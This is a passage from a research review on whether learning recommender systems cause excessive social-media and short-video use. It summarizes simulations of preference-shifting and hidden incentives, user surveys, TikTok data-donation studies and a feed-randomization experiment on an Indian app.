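However, a much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the learning recommender kept learning to polarize users for so little extra reward. For the dispute over engagement, the result suggests that a sophisticated learned strategy may add little to a simple one. The comparison is imperfect because the crude recommender's random phase also showed users some opposing posts, which polarized them a little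 by chance. The simulation also measured clicks rather than time spent.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) directly compares a recommender that plans with one that doesn't. It represents a user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users tend to choose items close to their taste, with some randomness, and their taste drifts toward whatever they expect the feed to offer. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can satisfy them more reliably. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize present engagement and another to maximize total engagement over time.

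They then scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at that moment, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random.

| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
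| Taste after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users into an easy region, where they chose things that had no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept users close to their original tastes, but engagement was even lower than with the short-sighted recommender.

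Carroll and colleagues built the easy regions into their model and chose a setting in which a planning system would act on the incentive to shift tastes. They say not all real settings will have this property. Tastes can also shift without overuse, as when someone comes to love jazz through a recommender and is glad of it.

A further test by Carroll and colleagues shows that such a recommender doesn't need to experiment on people. They trained a neural network on records of simulated users to predict how the users' tastes would change, then trained recommenders using the network in place of the users. The long-horizon recommender still learned to shift users' tastes, which supports Kenton and colleagues' warning about user models built from past records.

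### Planning hidden in the training process

A recommender trained only for immediate results can still behave as if it planned ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrate this with a toy news site in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A small neural network predicts which type of article each visitor will click, and training rewards it only for the accuracy of its current prediction. The simulation assumes that putting a topic at the top of the page always increases the visitor's interest in it, and that visitors who dislike the top article come back less often. Accuracy can therefore improve because the network predicts better or because the remaining visitors become more predictable.

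The researchers then added an outer loop that trained 20 copies of the network side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. A copy that happens to have made its audience predictable scores well when the loop compares the copies, even though no single training step rewarded it for that. The toy site's rules guarantee that interests and audiences shift even without the outer loop, but the loop made the shift larger.

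In a simpler test, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point on its next turn. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, so the learner should never have made the sacrifice. A standard learner almost never made it without an outer loop, but often did with the loop and a large population of copies. Q-learning kept making the sacrifice in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current sacrifice with the reward from the previous sacrifice.

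This makes real recommenders harder to classify. A company that runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most use is applying a similar outer loop by hand. Even if the company's code contains a one-step model, the whole process could still be optimizing over a long horizon. Kenton and colleagues found the same ambiguity with the thermostat and its engineers.

### Overuse without planning

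Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, present a model in which overuse occurs even though the recommender does not plan and the user does not change. They start with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of chips. A host who thinks the guest is enjoying the chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may much prefer that it stay empty.

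In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, there is a probability p that it appealed to the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides. After each video there is also a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. The average length of a session, in videos, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

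The first term is how much the user wants to watch, and the second is how much more they watch because they can't stop. That second term is excessive use in the sense of this report. The user's net benefit from a session is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of a video the user wants, and W is the value of doing something else instead. With q = 0.9, v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

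| p | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 1 |

A platform that can only see session length would think each row of the table was better than the one above it. At p = 0.96 the net benefit would be negative, and users would stop opening the app because the model assumes they foresee this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves users with a net benefit of exactly zero. In the model, the platform wants users to be happy but gets this result because it wrongly assumes that people watch what they want to watch.

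More impulsive appeal isn't always bad for users. If videos with a high p are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of benefit when p stays the same, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have answered the question.

The platform here only has to find out which kinds of video go with longer sessions and show more of them, and it could do that with the same feed for everyone. A recommender that picks each video to maximize the chance that the user will watch another would also tend toward a high p.

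Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the effect of a feature such as autoplay depends on the content it plays, and the formula also gives one reason why it might. Suppose autoplay raises p by 0.05. At p = 0.5, this adds about 0.2 videos to a session, but at p = 0.9 it adds 10. Tests of autoplay on a dull feed and on a compelling one could therefore produce very different results, even if autoplay raised p by the same amount in both.

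The model's main simplification is that it draws each video independently from a mix that stays fixed during a session, however the user responds. It therefore shows that overuse can arise even when the recommender doesn't adapt to the user during a session, but it can't show how much adapting would add to overuse.

### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build on that idea but ask what users choose, not how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its pull at the moment of choice. Users pick the option with the highest score:

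λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that temptation dominates. Users can also choose something off the platform, such as sleep. Here is an invented case with λ = 0.4:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Science video | 7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Prank clip | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Sleep | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If the platform offers only the documentary, the user goes to bed. If it offers the science video, the user watches it and gains 7. If it adds the prank clip, the user watches that instead and gains 3, which is less than they would have gained from sleep. A recommender trained to show the video the user is most likely to choose would show the prank clip, even without planning.

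The remedy doesn't require planning either. Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender with full information about users and items, and about how likely each outside option is, maximizes users' enrichment by choosing the best item in each round. When the alternative is valuable, such as studying for an exam, the best choice may be to recommend nothing. In this model, then, the recommender's objective matters more than how far ahead it plans.

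A real platform would have to estimate both values from data. Anwar and colleagues do this by assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. If people rated prank clips as impulsively as they clicked on them, the method would fail. The model also fits platforms where people choose from a list, such as YouTube or Netflix, better than feeds where the next item appears automatically.

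### Simulated users who plan and users who act on habit

In two simulation studies, the user also learns. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) models each user as combining two ways of making decisions. The model-free part repeats whatever was rewarded before, like a habit. The model-based part plans using an internal map of which actions lead where. A weight β sets the balance between them. Users move between states such as good health, social media use and the aftereffects of too much use.

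The recommender in these simulations is a multi-armed bandit, a program that keeps a running average of the reward from each type of content and mostly shows the type with the highest average. Recent responses count for more, so it adapts as users change. It doesn't calculate how its current choice will affect later rewards.

Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings. Simulated users who put more weight on planning were more likely to find the best long-run behavior. When the researchers hid the healthy state from the users' internal maps, many more failed to find that behavior. But the researchers count any user who isn't following the best policy as addicted, which would include someone who is still learning.

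In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) define addiction more narrowly, as choosing short-term rewards too often. They simulated each type of user 200 times, for 100,000 steps each. The standard recommender earned a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user refused. Most users ended up in addiction-like patterns when most content was addictive, while users gradually left the platform when most content was not. Few users in either case settled into moderate use.

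A later version of the model added a second module that earned points when users avoided content and lost points when sessions ran long. This made use more moderate, but many users eventually left. The combination worked better when the module that promoted engagement learned more slowly, which gave the second module time to discourage long sessions. The most stable version was the paired recommender, in which every interaction updated both modules. It substantially reduced addiction-like behavior in all the groups without sacrificing engagement.

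The benefit of slower learning slightly supports Crook, since it suggests that how fast a recommender adapts can matter. But the simulations did not include a recommender that never learned, so they can't show how much of the addiction-like behavior came from learning. Much of the difference between the groups came from how addictive the content was, which Livella and colleagues set in advance. They also note that all their data are synthetic.

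### The economics of addiction applied to viewing records

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, start from real viewing records. One dataset covers about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers, and the other comes from 1,411 users of Kuaishou. The researchers fitted this equation to each viewing session:

preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

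C measures time spent on the present video, and T is a discounted total of earlier watching in the same session. If w is positive, earlier watching makes present watching more rewarding, which economists call reinforcement. Nobody can observe preference directly, so Xu and colleagues used the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction of the video that the user watched as a proxy.

They found a positive w in both datasets. The reward from watching rose for the first 6.7 minutes of a session in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other, then fell as users tired. On a platform with mixed content, the rise lasted two to three minutes for videos, and there was almost no rise on a shopping site.

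The title calls this addiction, but the equation covers at most half of what economists mean by the word. It measures reinforcement within a session but not self-control, so a person who happily watches for seven minutes and stops would fit it well. A positive w could also arise because the recommender finds better videos as the session goes on, or because the people who keep watching are the ones enjoying themselves.

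Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate the users, then used it to test feeds that mixed in more categories and less popular videos. With these feeds, the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. This suggests that runs of similar videos prolong watching, and that a simple reordering could shorten it. However, the study used the same fitted equation to reward the simulated users during training and to measure their addiction. The result is a prediction that still needs to be tested on people.

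### Which results need a long horizon

The models differ in how much of the effect remains when the recommender has no reason to plan.

| Model | Effect on users | What remains without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Polarized users who click more | No reason to show posts that users rarely click |
| Carroll and colleagues | Tastes that are easier to satisfy | A smaller shift in the same direction |
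| Krueger and colleagues | More predictable interests and audience | A slower and smaller shift |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Sessions longer than users want | The whole effect |
| Anwar and colleagues | Tempting items chosen over better ones | The whole effect |
| Livella and colleagues | Addiction-like use | The whole effect |

A recommender needs a long horizon when it must accept less engagement now to get more later, as with item B or the posts that left-wing users rarely click. A short-sighted system will pick the most tempting item if that item also produces the most engagement today. This is the case in all three of the models most directly about overuse.

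A system that ignores its own influence can also do harm. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman et al., 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful content, though users can find it elsewhere. If users' tastes are fixed, showing them the items they are most likely to click also minimizes harm, because it keeps them on the platform. But if recommendations change their tastes, the same policy can lead them toward harmful material.

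Planning can also make a recommender less likely to wear users out. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) assumes that good recommendations bring users back more often, but that heavy use wears out their interest, which recovers when they rest. A system that maximizes long-term engagement will then sometimes tell users to take a break. In the three-day example, if item B is replaced with an item C that gives 50 minutes but takes 15 off every later day, the system that looks one day ahead picks C each day. It gets 50, 35 and 20 minutes, or 105 in total. The planner picks A, A, C and gets 130, because it avoids wearing the user out before the last day.

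### What simulation can establish

A simulation can show that something is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans showed in simulation that a program rewarded for clicks can learn to polarize people through an ordinary learning method, even if nobody designed it to. A simulation can also show the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, for example, that planning shifts tastes more when some tastes are easier to satisfy.

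These models cannot show how large the effects are in deployed systems. The 31% gain in engagement that Carroll and colleagues found depends on how much more predictable they made the simulated users in the easy regions. The 10 extra minutes in the three-day example depend on an invented habit strength. If that strength were 4 minutes a day, the planner would behave exactly like the short-sighted system. Live tests of reinforcement learning can measure the difference in real users, but they usually measure engagement rather than regret.

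Real systems also face a harder learning problem. The simulated recommenders had thousands of trials to learn from, with only a few types of user and content. On a real platform, one video's effect on next week's use is probably tiny compared with the effects of everything else that changes in a person's week. The reward may also cover too short a period. The rewards used for the music and Pinterest recommenders described earlier would leave out the extra minutes that item B brings on later days, so they would not train the recommenders to build habits.

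## Surveys and usage records

Simulated users behave as researchers program them to, so evidence about real people has to come from other sources. Crook's claim is based on two surveys of users. Other researchers have collected viewing records from TikTok users and compared them with answers to questionnaires about addiction.

### The two surveys behind the claim

For *Excessive use of online video streaming services*, Hasan, Jha and Liu (2018) surveyed 490 regular users of YouTube, Netflix or Amazon Prime. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each of them 50 cents.

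Participants rated how much they agreed with a series of statements. Six were about excessive use, such as often watching for longer than intended, feeling guilty about watching, and thinking they were addicted. Another six were about frequently watching recommended videos after the current one, and frequently using recommendations to narrow down options, pick a video, save time searching, or find new or popular content.

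Hasan and colleagues analyzed the answers with partial least squares structural equation modeling. This method combines the answers on each topic into one score, then estimates how strongly each score predicts excessive use when the others stay the same.

| Predictor of excessive use | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Lack of self-control | 0.282 |
| Watching to find information | 0.233 |
| Lack of self-esteem | 0.204 |
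| Use of recommendations | 0.180 |
| Watching to pass the time | Not significant |
| Watching for entertainment | Not significant |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A person whose use of recommendations is one standard deviation above average would score 0.18 standard deviations higher on excessive use, or slightly less than a quarter of a point on the rating scale.

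Together, the predictors accounted for 51% of the variation in excessive-use scores. Removing the recommendation score lowered this by 2.5 percentage points, to 48.5%. Removing the three motives instead lowered it by 5.9 points, and removing self-control and self-esteem lowered it by 19.9. The 2.5 points exclude any variation that the recommendation score and the other predictors account for jointly. Alone, the recommendation score accounted for about 10% of the variation. Both the 2.5 points and the 10% measure only how well people's answers about recommendations predict their answers about overuse, and neither is a share of viewing time.

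The survey did not measure how a recommender learns or what it optimizes for. Hasan and colleagues assumed that recommendations were similar across users and platforms, so the scores reflect how much people said they used recommendations, not differences between systems. Some of the survey's statements would also fit a system with few of the properties Crook has in mind. For example, the same list of popular videos, shown to everyone, can introduce people to trending content. Someone who frequently watches the recommended video next may also have left autoplay on, which the survey did not ask about separately.

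The other survey, *Exploring the mechanism of social media addiction* (Cao, Gong and colleagues, 2020), covered 505 users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app. It tested a model in which addiction depends on how attached people are to the platform, both emotionally and for its usefulness. In the model, attachment depends on enjoyment, social interaction, informational support, system quality and personalization.

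Personalization is therefore one of several influences on attachment, and it is linked to addiction only through attachment. Everyone in the survey used WeChat, so the study could not compare a recommender that learns with one that doesn't. The personalization score measures only how well the service seemed to fit the user, so two people could rate WeChat differently even if its software treated them the same way.

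### Which way the link runs

People who already watch too much may come to depend on recommendations, which would be reverse causation. Someone who opens YouTube for one video and then can't stop needs another video, and the recommended one is the easiest to reach. Hasan and colleagues questioned people only once, so their results could look the same whether recommendations led to overuse or overuse led people to rely on recommendations. Similarly, people already attached to WeChat may judge it to be more personal.

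The recommendation score shared only about 2% of its variation with the hours people said they watched. If recommendations caused overuse by keeping people watching, those who relied on them most should also have watched for longer. The result is weak evidence against that explanation, because people reported their hours from memory and in broad bands. It does suggest that heavy users of recommendations differed from others more in how they felt about their viewing than in how much of it they reported.

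Surveying the same people more than once can help show whether depression comes before overuse or after it. *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students* (Zhan and Zhu, 2025) systematically reviewed 28 studies, 26 of which measured everything at a single time. Many of those 26 treated depression, anxiety or loneliness as a cause of addiction to short videos. In the one study that followed students over time, with 331 participants in Xi'an, overuse predicted depression, but depression did not significantly predict overuse. The remaining study was an experiment in which mindfulness training reduced addiction scores.

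No study in the review followed students over time to see whether personalized recommendations came before overuse. In fact, only three of the 28 covered the platforms at all, compared with 21 that covered psychological factors:

- A survey of 664 students in Shaanxi province named the platform as an influence, along with poor self-control and content that met students' needs.
- A study of persuasive design combined a questionnaire for 183 people with ten interviews. It linked TikTok with complaints about spending too much time and being unable to stop.
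- A third study surveyed 1,615 students, mainly about bullying, and examined brain activity in another 112. Higher addiction scores went with stronger activity in two brain regions.

Zhan and Zhu conclude from the first and third of these that personalized recommendation significantly influences addiction. The design of the studies doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because neither study changed what anyone's feed recommended. A difference in brain activity between more and less addicted students could be a cause of their viewing, a result of it, or a result of something else. The review also provides little evidence of how much platforms matter compared with psychology, because the count of 21 to three reflects what researchers chose to ask about.

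### Answers from a single questionnaire

When each person answers all the questions in one sitting, two scores can be correlated because of how people answer, which is called shared-method bias. For example, some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. If this tendency accounted for a fifth of the variation in each of two scores, the scores would have a correlation of 0.2 even if nothing else connected them.

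Hasan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between using recommendations and excessive use. Their results allow a rough check of whether a general habit of agreeing with survey statements produced it. Participants rated statements about self-control and self-esteem in the same questionnaire, so a strong tendency to agree should have made those scores correlate with the recommendation score too. Both correlations were below 0.1, so this habit explains little of the result. A narrower bias could still matter, because people who feel bad about their viewing may blame recommendations and so remember using them more often.

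*Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, a working paper by Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025, updated June 2026), reports a German survey that asked people how six features affected their use of online services. The research institute WIK questioned 3,252 people aged 16 and over, each randomly assigned to answer about one kind of service that they used: social networks, video-sharing platforms or online shops. Participants saw a short description and a picture of each feature and said whether the services they used had it. If so, they rated its effect on the time they spent from 1 (much less use) to 5 (much more use), where 3 meant no effect.

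| Feature | Average rating, all services |
|---|---|
| Personalized content | 3.27 |
| Endless scrolling or autoplay | 3.27 |
| Visible likes, ratings and similar | 3.15 |
| Notifications | 3.12 |
| Content available for a limited time | 2.99 |
| Game-like elements | 2.92 |

Personalization tied with endless scrolling and autoplay, and both were rated significantly higher than notifications. But no participant rated the two features in the second row side by side, because the survey asked about autoplay only on video platforms and about endless scrolling only on social networks and in shops. On social networks, 41% of those who noticed personalization said it made them spend more time, and 40% said the same of endless scrolling. On video platforms, personalization had the highest rating, and autoplay was rated lower than endless scrolling was on the other services.

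The survey can therefore rank users' impressions, with some gaps, but not the features' real effects. For most features, the majority of users reported no effect on their time. Harpenau and colleagues suspect that people underestimate the effects, since experiments often find that such features increase use. The size of the error may also vary by feature. Notifications are easy to notice, and users who turn off autoplay can compare their use before and after. But few people have used their favorite app without personalization, so most have to guess its effect.

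The ratings also came only from people who said a service had the feature. Between 9% and 23% of those who said none of their services used it had switched it off at some point, so some of the people a feature bothered most may not have rated it.

Harpenau and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores on a version of the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a six-question test. They added up each person's ratings of the features that person had noticed. Among video platform users, 25% of those whose total showed a clear increase in time spent were at risk of addiction, compared with 15% of the others. The gap was about the same on social networks. It can't be attributed to the recommender, because the total combines personalization with notifications and other features. Harpenau and colleagues also warn that a third factor may make some people prone both to addiction and to the influence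 of these features. Someone with little self-control, for example, might score high on both.

### Viewing records from TikTok

Records of what people watched don't depend on their memory. European data protection law gives people a right to obtain the data a company holds about them, and some researchers pay users to request their files and pass them on. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) describes one such collection. The researchers recruited 347 TikTok users through Twitter and Facebook, about half of them in Africa, and received records of 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022.

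The files list each video and when the user started watching it. Zannettou and colleagues counted the time between the start of one video and the start of the next as viewing time, unless it was longer than 105 seconds, which they treated as a break. They then lined up users' records by first active day, second active day and so on, skipping days without any viewing.

| Average for participants | First active day | Around day 120 |
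|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched per active day | 29 | 50 |
| Videos viewed per active day | 107 | More than 200 |
| Accounts followed | 40 | 350 |
| Videos from unfollowed accounts watched to the end | About 45% | About 45% |
| Videos from unfollowed accounts liked | 6% | 12% |

The increase in time would be expected if a recommender gradually learned how to keep people watching. But people did not finish a larger share of videos, as they should have if it was also getting better at picking videos they wanted to see. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to predict who will finish a short video, and that TikTok may mix in videos people will skip in order to keep them coming back, much as unpredictable rewards keep gamblers playing. Users may also have become pickier as the feed improved, which would hide the improvement. The rise in likes fits a feed that was getting better,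 but it could also mean that people became more used to pressing the button.

Time spent could have risen even if the feed had not improved. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that using apps more now leads people to use them more later, and this effect is enough to produce some increase. Participants also followed more accounts, and the supply of videos may have changed during those months. Zannettou and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than the recommender may have affected their results.

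Self-selection is also a problem, because all the participants were still using TikTok and had been for at least three months. Suppose 100 people each start at 30 minutes a day, then half rise to 50 minutes while the other half fall to 10 and later delete the app. Average use is still 30 minutes before the second group leaves, but only the first group can donate their records later, and those records show an increase of 20 minutes. In the study, only 26% of participants had as many as 120 active days. Zannettou and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at these people alone, so the increase did not come from light users dropping out of the later averages. That check could not account for people who had left TikTok before the study began.

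### How much of the feed followed users' tastes

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same records to estimate how much of the feed was personalized. They looked at the first 1,000 videos of 220 users. A video counted as following the user's tastes if, for instance, it had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. They treated the other videos as attempts to explore new interests.

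Some matches happen by chance, because many unrelated videos have the same hashtags. To measure this, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between users, so that each feed contained videos that TikTok had shown to many different people. About 20% of the videos in the shuffled feeds matched, compared with a little over half in the real ones. They also tested five automated accounts that had no real interests and watched, skipped, liked or followed by preset rules, and 31% of the videos shown to these accounts matched. Allowing for chance, they concluded that between 30% and 50% of the videos followed users' tastes.

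The study shows that TikTok personalizes a large part of the feed and starts doing so quickly. The personalized share stopped rising after about 100 videos, and some of the early increase occurred only because new users did not yet have 50 earlier videos to compare with. At participants' first-day viewing rate, 1,000 videos would take only nine or ten days to watch, so the study can't show whether personalization changed over the four months in which daily viewing time rose.

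The share of matches also can't be used to identify agent-like properties. A simple program that showed more videos with the same hashtags as those a user had liked would produce a high share. A recommender that planned ahead might produce a lower one, if it gave up some easy matches to discover new interests. Vombatkere and colleagues also scored how specific each recommendation was to its user, and found no correlation between that score and how long people watched. However, hashtags are a crude guide to what a video is about, so the score may have missed much of what made a video appealing.

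### Matching questionnaires to usage logs

Long viewing times don't show that people watch more than they would choose to. Two studies from 2025 therefore combined usage records with questions about addiction. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users in the United States, the United Kingdom and other European countries. They classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. These people either scored 3 or more out of 5 on at least four of six questions, or agreed that they were addicted to TikTok. Only 187 people met both criteria, although 358 met the first and 276 met the second.

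The researchers then obtained usable TikTok records from 107 of the participants.

| | Highly likely addicted | Less likely addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched per day | 1 hour 27 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average session | 8.6 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Average gap between sessions | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 29% |

The differences in daily time and in the gaps between sessions were statistically significant, but the small difference in session length was not. The people who were likely to be addicted watched more because they came back more often.

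The likely addicted users returned frequently, but their sessions were not longer, which fits poorly with a simple version of either explanation. Their sessions should have been longer if autoplay and endless scrolling were harder for these users to resist, or if the recommender worked by making it hard to leave. Notifications or habit could explain the frequent returns. So could a recommender that had made earlier visits rewarding, a delayed effect that long-horizon optimization would aim for. But these users did not finish a larger share of their videos, so there is no direct sign that their feeds suited them better.

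Yang and colleagues also trained programs to identify the likely addicted users from their viewing records. The best program did only moderately well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Some people who report harm watch less than heavy viewers who report none.

That result matters for a much larger study, *Can't Stop Scrolling*, in which Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues worked with one of China's largest short-video platforms. They gave a similar questionnaire to 239 users and compared the answers with the platform's logs. From these cases they identified signs of addiction, including daily watch time, viewing at night and the number of different video categories. They then used a model based on such signs to extend the addiction labels to a dataset of 10,111 users. All but 25 came from a random sample of the platform's users, and the researchers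 estimated their addiction status from their profiles and behavior.

In the larger dataset, addicted users watched for longer, especially at night, and saw a narrower range of content. Viewing frequency was a less reliable sign of addiction, which fits poorly with the frequent returns that Yang and colleagues found on TikTok. The larger dataset adds less evidence than its size suggests, because the addiction labels depend partly on the behavior the study then describes. If a model uses long watch time to help decide who is addicted, the users it labels as addicted will tend to have long watch times. The evidence linking questionnaire answers to behavior still comes from the 239 people who answered.

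The narrower range of content could mean that the recommender had found what kept these users watching and showed them more of it. A recommender that simply matched content to past tastes would have narrowed it too. Users could also have narrowed their own feeds, since any recommender is likely to show more football to someone who watches football clips for three hours a night.

Self-selection affects both studies. Wang and colleagues found that 57% of the people they surveyed were addicted. By the same rule, 358 of the 1,590 TikTok users, or 23%, would count as addicted. The platforms and countries differ, but part of the gap may come from who volunteered. Wang and colleagues recruited adults through research websites and posts on WeChat. Among the TikTok users, those who were highly likely to be addicted made up 27% of the people surveyed but 36% of those who donated usable records. We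 therefore can't use either sample to estimate how common addiction is among all users. The comparisons between groups could also be wrong if addicted people who volunteer differ from those who don't.

### No comparison without learning

Even perfect records from a random sample would not answer the main question, because everyone in these TikTok studies used a recommender that was learning from them. Suppose its learning added 30 minutes a day to each person's use. People would still differ in how long they watched, and self-control, loneliness or free time would predict those differences, but learning would not, since it affected everyone equally. The records could look the same if learning added nothing and people watched the extra 30 minutes because they liked short videos.

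For this reason, the small contribution of recommendations in the survey by Hasan and colleagues is not good evidence that recommenders matter little. The large contribution of self-control also does not show that users are mainly responsible for their overuse. Weak self-control may determine which people a feed can keep watching, in which case the feed is still a cause of their overuse.

Comparing people whose feeds are more and less personalized can't easily show whether personalization makes them watch for longer. In a study of what drives personalization on TikTok, Vombatkere and colleagues compared the quarter of users whose feeds had the most matches to their tastes with the quarter whose feeds had the fewest. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Part of this difference arises because the study used likes to identify matches. The rest is hard to interpret,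 because people who like many videos give the recommender more to learn from and probably also enjoy TikTok more. If they watched for longer, either could be the reason.

The automated accounts don't solve this problem, since they used TikTok's normal recommender and differed from real users only in their behavior. Only the shuffled feeds in these studies did not follow any one user's responses, and nobody watched them.

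## Experiments that switch personalization off

Switch-off experiments remove personalization and measure how use changes. Several teams have run them on TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, X and an Indian app. They replaced the normal feed with anything from random posts to the newest posts by followed accounts, and the choice of replacement affects what each experiment measures.

### Random posts on an Indian app

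*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes the largest experiment, which ran on an app with about 200 million monthly users. The paper uses the pseudonym TipTop for the app. Its interface resembles TikTok's, and it grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. Users can post videos, images or text. Religious posts and good-morning greetings are especially common, and people often forward them on WhatsApp.

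From February 10, 2023, until the end of the year, the platform showed about 2 million randomly chosen users posts that it had not matched to their tastes. Another 6 million randomly chosen users kept the normal feed. Users in both groups had agreed to such tests by accepting the app's terms, but they didn't know they were taking part. Participants in smaller studies usually know what the researchers have changed, which can influence their behavior and answers.

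Kalra analyzed 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Of these, 63,041 had the random feed. The averages for the first month were:

| Per person | Normal feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Logins | 21.6 | 20.3 | −6% |
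| Seconds per post | 104 | 78 | −25% |
| Minutes per login | 20 | 13.5 | −32% |

The last two rows are each one average divided by another. They show that time fell much more than the number of posts because people moved on from each post sooner. Kalra also calculated time per post for each person separately, and the average fell even further, by 42%. A note under one of the paper's charts describes an increase in time per post, but the regression results and the totals both show a decrease.

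The decrease is clear among the fifth of users who had seen the smallest share of toxic posts before the experiment. (Kalra counts a post as toxic if a Google program rates its text as abusive.) With the random feed, these users viewed as many posts as similar users with the normal feed but spent 25% less time in the app. They seem to have kept scrolling but found less worth stopping for.

The estimate for time is much less precise than the one for posts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.7 hours a month, or roughly 20% to 52% of normal use. Normal use is also light, at seven hours a month, or about 15 minutes a day. Many TikTok users spend 50 minutes or more a day, so the percentage may not apply to heavier use.

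Most of the lost time came from shorter visits, since people opened the app almost as often as before. On TikTok, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that the people most likely to be addicted came back more often but did not stay longer each time. Both results may be right, since the apps and their users are different. But the difference is a reason not to assume that whatever adds minutes to an app also produces the behavior that goes with high addiction scores.

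### What the random feed took away

TipTop's normal recommender is a factorization model. Like the similarity search at X, it gives each user and each post a list of numbers. It scores a post for a user by multiplying the numbers in the same position on the two lists and adding up the results.

Suppose each user and post had only two numbers, one for devotional content and one for comedy. For a user with (0.9, 0.2), a devotional post with (1.0, 0.1) would score 0.92 and a comedy post with (0.1, 1.0) would score 0.29. In the real system, the numbers have no labels because the model learns them from past engagement.

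Every day, the platform replaced each participant's numbers with random ones from around the average. If our user's numbers became (0.4, 0.5), the comedy post would rank first, by 0.54 to 0.45. The app still ranked posts, but it no longer used the person's own numbers.

Posts in the random feed averaged about 101,000 views each, compared with 242,000 in the normal feed. The experiment therefore removed popular posts as well as posts suited to each user. Showing everyone the same popular posts would probably have reduced time spent by less, so the 35% figure likely overstates how much matching posts to individual tastes adds.

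The system that produced this effect was also fairly basic. It ranked new posts daily using what it had learned from past engagement, and nothing in Kalra's description suggests that it planned ahead. It was much less agent-like than the reinforcement learner that Crook scored, yet people used the app far less without it. That fits the rival explanation, in which a simple method finds enough appealing content to keep people watching. Crook could reply that even this model pursued engagement and learned tastes that nobody programmed, and that a more sophisticated system might have added still more time, which the experiment could not test.

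Kalra's results are also relevant to the idea that recommenders gain engagement by changing what people like. People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they shared a larger proportion of those they saw. In Kalra's fitted model, a 1% cut in toxic posts seen reduces toxic posts shared by only 0.16%. Kalra's survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. If tastes change this slowly, a recommender would gain little from the taste-shifting strategies in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. However, Kalra's figure comes from a single month and one kind of content, and taste for toxic posts may be unusually stable.

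### Where the time went

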